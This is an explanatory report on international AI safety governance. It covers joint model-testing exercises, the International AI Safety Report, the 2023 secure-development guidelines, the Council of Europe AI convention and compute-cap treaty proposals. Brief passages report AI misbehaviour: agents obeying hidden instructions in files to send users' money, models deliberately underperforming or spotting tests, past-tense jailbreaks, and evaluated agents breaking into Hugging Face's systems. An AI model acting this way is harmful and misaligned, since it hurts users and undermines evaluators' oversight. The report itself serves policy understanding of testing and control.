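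The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) mission statement describes the members as technical organisations. The American institute took the chair. NIST's fact sheet for the meeting, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, lists four areas of work: research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. Members also agreed that risk assessments of models should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many interested parties, repeated over time and reproducible, but they did not say which risks would be too high.

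The announcement came with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content such as sexual abuse imagery and impersonation. The American aid agency USAID set aside $3.8 million for work in its partner countries, and this research was only part of that work. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The Knight Foundation promised $3 million, and two smaller donors together promised $1.25 million. These sums reach the announced total if only one year of the Korean and Australian money is counted. The fact sheet lists no money for joint tests or a secretariat, so each member had to pay for its own part in them.

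### One model, three scores

The first joint exercise took place just before the San Francisco meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

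The reading test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether a model makes up an answer. The three institutes ran the test on the same model in different ways.

| Institute | Solved examples shown first | Instructions | Told to reason step by step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | Basic | No | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | No | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Detailed, and refined for this test | Yes | 82.7 |

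The British and American scores are 9.4 points apart. The margins of error are less than half a point each, so chance does not explain the gap.

Instructions matter partly because of how answers are scored. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's answer that belongs to the correct one) with recall (the share of the correct answer that the model gave). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose the correct answer is "Duke William" and the model writes "Duke William of Normandy". Its recall is 100%, but only two of its four words match, so its precision is 50% and its score is 67%. A model with the same knowledge that was told to answer as briefly as possible would write "Duke William" and score 100%.

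None of the three scores is wrong. The American institute was closer to measuring what the model can do with expert help, while the British institute was closer to measuring what it does when asked plainly. But if governments had agreed that a model scoring 80 needs extra safeguards, Llama would have needed them based on the American score but not on the British or Singaporean scores.

The institutes intended to run the mathematics test in nearly the same way, but Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 96.4% for the United States. An institute working alone might have published the lower figure without noticing a problem. By exchanging code and reading the model's answers together, staff found that their programs extracted answers differently and allowed responses of different lengths. A response cut off by the length limit gets no credit, even if the model was about to solve the problem.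 After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for Britain.

### Ten languages, then agents

On 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the first findings from its second exercise in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore led the work, and every member except the United States took part. The participants tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, hold in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks.

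People fluent in each language judged the answers. On average they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which is which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

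The institutes also had a third AI model mark the answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. Its marks differed from the human judges' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had begun with a warning and then given harmful help anyway, and the marking model had marked the answer as acceptable because of the warning.

Translation also caused problems. One prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's poems no longer tested anything for the Canadian team, because his copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Institutes using the same questions may therefore be running different tests.

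In the third exercise, published in July 2025, members moved on to testing AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate sets of tests. The same nine members took part.

In the part that Singapore led, two agents faced tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages. Some requests were plainly malicious. Others were harmless, but the agent would find a hidden instruction in a file, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, much lower rates than those of the models in the second exercise. That comparison exaggerates the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless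 tasks.

A few agents noticed that they were in a simulation. Some of them completed a harmful task while warning the user never to do it in the real world. A year later, testers saw much more serious behaviour of this kind in Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Britain led the other part, on hacking. Institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, changing one setting at a time, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) described the AI Office's role as contributing technical expertise.

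Most small changes to the test setup did not move the scores much, although the first exercise gave some reason to expect that they would. Rewording the prompt or removing one of the agents' tools made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text that a model could process had almost no effect. The choice of challenges mattered far more. Under the standard prompt, one model averaged 67.5% on the easier set and 10.5% on the harder one.

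Results also varied when models repeated the same challenge. Each model tried every challenge ten times. On 49% of the challenges in the easier set, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. For the other model, the figure was 57%. A single attempt at such a challenge is therefore an unreliable measure of whether a model can solve it. The published results on languages in the second exercise, and on fraud and leaks in the third, rest on a single run for each model and language. They are good evidence of where testing goes wrong but weaker evidence of how safe the models were.

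### New names

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the American centre to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. Singapore and Canada kept "safety" in their institutes' names.

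The Network had lost some momentum by then. Slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, show that the Network had no settled chair between the Paris summit in February 2025 and July. The United States did not take part in the second and third exercises, although the hacking tests used software that its institute had written. But it had not left the Network, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists American representatives among those who met in Vancouver in July 2025.

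That December, at a meeting the United States hosted in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In the announcement, ministers and officials spoke of trust, adoption, jobs and rigorous testing, and the word "safety" appears only in the group's old name.

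### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they run it;
- publish their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary performance;
- check results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts;
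- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give margins of error and make test conditions realistic;
- consider other languages and cultures.

Few testers would object to any of this, but much of it answers problems that the institutes had met in their own exercises.

The members left open which measures to put first when money is short, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete product as opposed to the model inside it. A fifth, more basic question was whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. For example, a high score on a biology test is worrying only if somebody can explain how it would help an attacker. The members did not make risk models a rule because some evaluations, such as comparisons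 of models on public tests, are not meant to assess harm.

The first guide to good practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and have software mark the answers. The guide advises evaluators who want to improve their prompts to split the questions into separate groups: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score. Otherwise the prompts may work only on the questions used to write them. The guide also advises keeping full logs, checking automatic marking against human judgement, and reporting any sign that a model knows it is being tested.

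One piece of advice was that evaluators should turn off internet access when a test does not need it, because models can look up the answers. In the same month, the British institute, which coordinates the Network, left Mythos 5 connected to the internet during the exercise in which the model acted against real organisations.

Under the guide, evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but they may use different prompts if they want to find the most each model can do. The American and British institutes could both have followed it and still reported the nine-point gap in their Llama reading scores. Each would have had to document its settings, though, so readers could have seen why the scores differed.

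Members also published three papers on the open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help an attacker. France advised institutes with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. Further guidance is due to focus on agents.

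### Retreat from safety, or a narrower job?

The change of name looks to some extent like a retreat, and the American institute's own account supports this reading. In 2024, the institute helped write a mission statement about understanding safety risks and sharing AI's benefits with countries at all stages of development. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that in the Network the institute seeks practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests.

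The July 2026 guide also leaves out the tests that bear most directly on the dangers ministers described at Seoul: staged attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It mostly leaves agents to other publications. The Network began with the easiest subject and may return to these later.

The Network's practical work had always been narrow, which supports the other reading. Under its old name, and while the Biden administration chaired it, the Network tested a model on school arithmetic and raised money for research on synthetic content. All three exercises focused more on methods than on findings about danger. Ten governments can also work together on measurement when they disagree about regulation. The United States stayed in the group, hosted the San Diego meeting, and supplied the draft guidelines that the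 Network's guide builds on. The British institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities under its new name, so a narrower Network did not mean that its members had stopped that work.

The second reading fits the Network's record better, because its work changed much less than its name. Its aims did shrink in one important respect. In San Francisco, members had wanted common approaches to interpreting test results, which governments would need before they could agree on a risk threshold. The 2026 guide excludes the interpretation of results.

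## The joint scientific report and the joint security guidelines

The institutes in the Network have mostly left others to interpret what their tests show about danger. Since 2024, a group of scientists has done part of that work in the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on advanced AI's capabilities, its risks and how to manage them. Within a month of the Bletchley summit, cybersecurity agencies produced another joint document, a set of guidelines for building AI systems securely that, like the report, involves no commitments from companies.

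### A report that governments commission but do not control

On 2 November 2023, a day after the Bletchley Declaration, governments at the summit agreed to support a report on the "State of the Science" of frontier AI. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the mandate and names 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU. One of the countries, Mexico, had not endorsed the declaration. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, to chair the work. The writers were to summarise existing research, publish before the next summit and make no recommendations on policy or regulation.

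The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the detailed rules in February 2024. Each participating government nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice while a report is being prepared and comments on drafts. Bengio chooses the writers, has the final say on the scope and the text, and decides when panel members cannot agree. A member who still objects to the near-final version may have the disagreement recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

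The UK government described these principles as inspired by bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). However, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to disown the findings later. No government approves the AI report, so Bengio's team could publish its first version six months after the summit. For the same reason, nominating an adviser does not mean a government accepts what the report says, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer saying so.

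The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists the panel's nominees as of July 2025. China's was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan's was the chief technology officer of Sony, and the American one was a lawyer at the Commerce Department. Some nominees could offer scientific criticism, while others were better placed to warn Bengio about what their governments would dislike.

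The ban on recommendations helps keep so many governments involved. A sentence recommending compulsory tests would press every nominating government to take a position, but governments that want a law and governments that do not can both accept a sentence about how unreliable the tests are. In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" and leave governments to decide how to respond. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

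Britain has gained influence over the report by doing its administrative work. Its AI institute has provided the secretariat from the start, and the UK government (2025) agreed to continue until the participants found a long-term international home for the report. By February 2026 the institute was sharing the job with Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio is scientific adviser, but the British Crown still owned the report's copyright.

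### The editions, and the American withdrawal

| Edition | Date | Governments that nominated advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 30 countries, including the United States, and the EU |
| First full report | January 2025 | 30 countries, including the United States, and the EU |
| Two shorter "key updates" | October and November 2025 | 30 countries and the EU, as of November |
| Second full report | February 2026 | 29 countries, without the United States, and the EU |

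The UN has also had a nominee throughout, and the OECD joined for the first full report. The interim version came out four days before its deadline, just before the Seoul summit. The full version was due by the end of 2024 and came out on 29 January 2025, still in time for the Paris summit.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they issued the first key update because a yearly report had proved too slow. The second update covered safeguards and risk management. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* still cited the February edition.

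The American absence from that edition was a late change. The July 2025 panel list had included the Commerce Department's lawyer, and as late as November, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) counted 30 countries on the panel. Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier versions of the 2026 report but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. It may have objected to the content, or the administration may have wanted fewer international commitments. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

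The report lost the formal support of the United States, the country with the most frontier developers, but went ahead because no government has a veto. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it. China stayed on the panel, although it had joined neither of the Seoul declarations.

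### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues call developers' safety frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but consider their effectiveness uncertain. Most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and outside auditors have no common standard. The strongest of the Seoul promises depends on a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, and there is no established way to check before a release whether that decision was right.

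The frameworks also rarely contain numerical limits on risk, which are normal in aviation and nuclear power. A nuclear regulator can set a maximum yearly probability of a serious reactor accident and ask the operator to show that its plant stays below that limit. AI companies mostly sort their models into risk levels, and similar labels lead to different actions at different companies. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would not release a model whose risk was "high" and would stop developing one whose risk was "critical". At Microsoft, either label called for further review and safeguards. Nvidia scored models from one to five, and even a model that scored five could go ahead if a committee approved a detailed risk assessment.

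The edition's other main criticism concerns the tests themselves. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its usefulness or danger afterwards. They give several causes:

- **Tests can measure the wrong thing.** In a multiple-choice exam, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut that would be no help with a real task.
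- **Equal scores can hide different behaviour.** In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models then made mistakes, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed.
- **Testers cannot try everything.** Some models that refuse a harmful request will answer it if the user puts it in the past tense.
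- **Models can behave differently when tested.** Some have deliberately underperformed in experiments, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

The last problem is the hardest for government institutes to deal with, because a model that detects it is being tested can still pass when they add more questions and improve the marking. Even without this problem, finding no flaw is weak evidence of safety, particularly when testers have little time or limited access, as the American and British institutes did in 2024.

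Parts of the edition were soon out of date. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People stopped them, so the incident does not contradict the February judgement. However, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body that Bengio co-chairs, treats it as a warning from a real system.

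### Where the report has been useful

The UK government expected the first full edition to inform the Paris summit, but little of its content appeared in the summit's statement, which had only a short passage on safety.

Researchers have made more visible use of the report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list of research priorities agreed by scientists from several countries, draws many of its proposals from the report. Bengio sits on the Consensus steering committee, so this is not fully independent evidence of the report's influence. But the committee also includes Chinese and American scientists, and the report gave them a common text to start from when their governments had few.

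The best example from lawmaking is indirect. The expert group that advised California's governor on frontier AI in 2025 cited the report, and legislators drew on the group's advice when they wrote SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. It is hard to say how much the law owes to the report, which made no recommendations that could be matched to specific clauses. Its contribution is more likely to be in the description of the problem, which legislators may draw from many sources.

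### The security guidelines of November 2023

The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* came out on 26 and 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after Bletchley. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the work with its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries endorsed the text, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023). ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* lists the countries, which include Chile, Nigeria and Poland as well as most of the partner governments, but not China or India. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir contributed to the drafting.

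CISA (2023) presented the guidelines as a complement to the White House commitments, but the guidelines have a different audience. The NCSC wrote them mainly for businesses that build products on models hosted by somebody else. The advice covers four stages of a system's life. The table gives one recommendation from each stage, with an invented example of a bank building a chatbot for its customers.

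| Stage | Recommendation | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Model the threats to the system | Work out what a thief could do with a chatbot that can see account details, before building it |
| Secure development | Secure the supply chain | Check where a downloaded model came from and whether anyone has altered it |
| Secure deployment | Protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on | Limit which staff and programs can reach the model and its data |
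| Secure operation and maintenance | Treat a major update like a new version | Repeat the security tests after changing the model or its instructions |

These measures are specific enough for an engineer to act on right away, unlike a promise to act "as appropriate". But SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated old security advice. The first item in Reed Smith's summary, for example, is the familiar advice to make staff aware of threats. The repetition is a minor flaw, since businesses were connecting new AI systems to valuable data and many had yet to apply the old advice to them.

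In April 2024 American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain expanded the 2023 guidelines' advice on the last two stages, in a guide for organisations that run AI systems built by others. In January 2025 Britain published a voluntary code of practice based on the 2023 guidelines. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification a few months later. In May 2025 most of the agencies behind the 2024 guide added guidance on protecting AI data.

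This series of documents is good evidence that other officials and standards writers found the guidelines useful, but weaker evidence that companies follow them. No company signs the guidelines or reports on them, so there are no signatures or reports to count. A bank that restricts access to its chatbot's data may have read the guidelines, but it may equally have followed an older standard or its insurer's demands. Customers can at least write a standard into a contract, and an auditor can check whether a company meets it.

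### Why the agencies could agree on details

Officials from 18 countries agreed on pages of specific security advice, while leaders at Bletchley and Seoul struggled to agree on any requirements. The advice was easier to agree on partly because it threatened no country's industry. A shared threshold for dangerous models might one day stop an American company from selling its best product, and the US government would have to defend that at home. Checking suppliers, as the guidelines advise, takes a company some staff time and may well save it money.

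The agencies had also published joint guidance before. Piracy Monitor's *UK, US and other cybersecurity agencies publish Guidelines for Secure AI System* traces the text to earlier British advice on secure development, an American framework for secure software, and "secure by design" principles that CISA, the NCSC and agencies from other countries had already issued together. Much of the drafting therefore involved adapting agreed language to AI, whereas ministers at Bletchley had no comparable body of language on catastrophic risk.

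Finally, the guidelines are voluntary. An agency could endorse them without new legislation, and a company could ignore them without breaking a commitment. That made agreement easier but can't fully explain it, because the scientific report is also voluntary and the United States still withdrew its support in 2026. How dangerous AI may become is a politically charged question even when no rule depends on the answer. The cybersecurity agencies avoided that question by advising businesses on how to protect a system, without saying how dangerous a system must be before its developer should keep it off the market.

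## Binding treaties and treaty proposals compared

A state that joins a treaty accepts a legal duty to the other members. The scientific report and the security guidelines are not binding, so the United States broke no law when it withdrew its support from the report, and a company can ignore the guidelines without breaking the law. The first international treaty on AI opened for signature in September 2024, but its main purpose is to protect human rights. Researchers and campaigners have designed treaties that deal directly with frontier AI, but no government has adopted any of them.

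### How a treaty becomes binding

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. A minister or diplomat signs the agreed text. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but it does not yet have to carry out the terms. It takes on that duty by ratifying the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in parliament. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. Most treaties with many members also need a set number of ratifications before they enter into force, which is when they first bind anyone.

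Treaties bind states, so they normally apply to companies through national law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives two American examples. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

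Binding rules can still be hard to enforce. If a state breaks them, other members can protest, impose sanctions or suspend their own obligations, but they can take the state to an international court only if it has accepted the court's jurisdiction. Many treaties also allow members to leave.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its binding Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and several Latin American countries had helped negotiate the text, but China had not. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), the negotiators took account of the G7 code and drew on the Bletchley Declaration, both of which are voluntary.

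The convention's text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each member to "adopt or maintain" measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit. If the system significantly affects people's rights, an applicant who is refused should be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority. Members must also have measures for assessing and reducing risks, keeping records and, "where appropriate", testing systems before their first use. They must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

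The word "maintain" lets a country comply with the convention through laws it already has. According to the explanatory report, the convention creates no new human rights obligations, and members may carry out many of its duties through administrative or non-binding measures.

**Private companies.** The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each member chooses between applying the convention's main duties and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the duties, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU applies the duties through its AI Act. According to the explanatory report, voluntary measures can meet this obligation, so a government could plausibly satisfy a binding treaty by asking companies for promises like those they made at the White House. A committee of the Council's parliamentary assembly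 (PACE) regretted that the draft did not cover public and private bodies equally.

Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still governs those activities. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

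The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* does not yet bind anyone in December 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more signatories had ratified the day after that list, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

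### Why the convention hardly touches frontier risk

The convention sets no level of danger at which anyone must stop and has no separate rules for the most capable models. Its research exemption would probably cover a model in training that could help someone design a biological weapon, until the model was released. If an intelligence agency used the model to protect national security, the security exemption would apply. If a private developer released it, the developer's home government could choose voluntary measures.

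A government could still use the convention to justify compulsory tests, because the duty to manage risks is broad enough to cover them and a catastrophe that killed many people would violate the right to life. But the convention lets each government decide whether to require them.

Abbott and colleagues' scale measures obligation, precision and delegation. The convention would score high on obligation once in force and low on the other two. Members must report on their measures within two years of joining, and each must have an independent body to oversee compliance at home. A conference of the members can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot rule on a breach. Members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The Seoul commitments are not legally binding, but a company's promise not to release a model above its own risk threshold is more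 specific about frontier AI than anything in the convention.

### Inspectors, certificates and red lines

Proposals for frontier AI treaties have often used nuclear arms control as a starting point. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) notes that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had by then expressed support for an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors check the declarations against what they find. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. An AI agency could inspect data centres and test models in a similar way.

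The comparison with nuclear material fails once a model has been trained, because its weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied quickly and sent abroad. An inspector who arrives after training may be too late, so Miotti and Wasil, and most of those who followed them, would control training itself. Miotti and Wasil's draft borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would ban training above a set amount of computation.

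Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different arrangement in 2023, in which an international organisation would certify countries, much as aviation bodies audit a country's supervision of its airlines. To be certified, a country would have to regulate its developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to buy goods made with AI from uncertified ones or to sell them specialised chips. The organisation could stay small because national regulators would do most of the inspecting. Companies would have a commercial reason to want their government to comply.

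Trade limits work best against countries that depend on their trading partners more than those partners depend on them. A small country would lose a great deal without a certificate. If the United States lost its certificate, its partners would probably ignore the rule, because following it would mean giving up most of the best models. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods involved AI from an uncertified country.

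Agreed prohibitions, often called red lines, need less institutional setup at the start. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human permission. They wanted robust enforcement but left its design to governments.

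States have banned a technology based on its purpose before. A protocol on blinding laser weapons prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. That ban is fairly easy to apply because a weapon's purpose is usually clear from its design. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and someone would have to test whether it can copy itself and decide what result would show that it can. Governments have not agreed on such a test, and by early December 2026 they had not agreed on red lines either.

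### Caps on computation, worked through

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have written the most detailed draft. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every intellectual task, until people know how to build it safely. They expect this could take decades.

The treaty proposals are meant to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use in training. More computation generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the total in advance.

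| What somebody wants to do | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Train a model with fewer than 10²² operations | Free to proceed |
| Train a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Report the plan, obtain approval and accept monitoring |
| Train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Train an existing model further, with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Own a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

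These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Existing laws use higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act starts its strictest duties at 10²⁵ operations and California's frontier law applies from 10²⁶, but neither bans training above its threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that the proposals generally set lower thresholds than laws do, and described computation as a first filter for models that may be dangerous.

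The H100, a common AI chip, can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice a training run uses only part of that capacity, say 40%. The time a run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips, their speed and the share of their capacity in use. For 1,000 chips and 10²⁴ operations:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The same calculation gives the times for other clusters. The last column shows Scher and colleagues' estimate of how easily governments could find a site of each size.

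| Chips | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Likely to be hard |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times for 16 chips, about a week and two years, because they assume faster, lower-precision arithmetic and 50% utilization. Under either set of assumptions, the cluster they leave unmonitored would need years to reach the ban's threshold.

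A cluster of 1,000 chips is the difficult case. Its owner could report a run of 10²² operations, finish it in a few hours and keep the machines running for a month. Because that report would look the same as an honest one, inspectors must also count the chips and monitor their use. An owner who declared nothing would be even harder to catch, because nobody knows whether intelligence agencies could find a site of that size. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $31 million, which many companies and nearly every government could afford.

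The draft deals with this by tracking chips from the factory. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities and register its chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. For a monitored training run, the developer would hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing before it could begin.

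The draft restricts research into better training methods as well as counting chips, because better methods let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²² after just over four years, an amount that anyone may use without reporting it. The research restriction is the draft's most intrusive provision, and Scher and colleagues themselves say such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

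### Could such a treaty work?

Some parts of the draft are easier to enforce than others. Very large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of land and electricity, and advanced chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Inspectors could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. A ban on research is much harder to check because research doesn't always need large facilities. Scher and colleagues reply that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That would make monitoring easier, but a government would still have to watch a whole profession. Devices inside the chips might one day replace some inspections, though Scher and colleagues expect versions that could withstand attacks by a capable state to take another two to five years to develop.

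A treaty without China would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They propose that the United States and China jointly control the treaty's governing council, with a veto each, and that each be able to verify compliance independently. The Soviet Union and the United States distrusted each other but accepted hundreds of inspections under their 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, though by then both wanted fewer warheads. Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Taiwan is a further problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. It already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and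 the IAEA, which could serve as a model.

The treaty would also have drawbacks even if everyone obeyed it. People could keep using existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But they would lose any discoveries that new general models might have made, some of which could save lives. Governments would gain powers over computers and researchers that an authoritarian leader could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is much worse, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. A reader who considers the chance far smaller, or expects safety research to succeed in time, can reasonably reject the treaty, since the case for it depends mostly on the size of the danger.

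Binding treaties can also take years to negotiate and ratify. The 1991 arms treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. The Council of Europe's preparatory committee adopted its outline for a convention in December 2021, and almost five years later the convention had one ratification. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need the governing council's agreement. They also propose to begin with transparency measures and build up to the full ban. These provisions would help with revising a treaty but would do little to bring one about sooner.

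Delay could also make the draft obsolete, because the draft is meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research. If a model with that ability already exists, limits on training are no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people run the model.

### The case for staying voluntary

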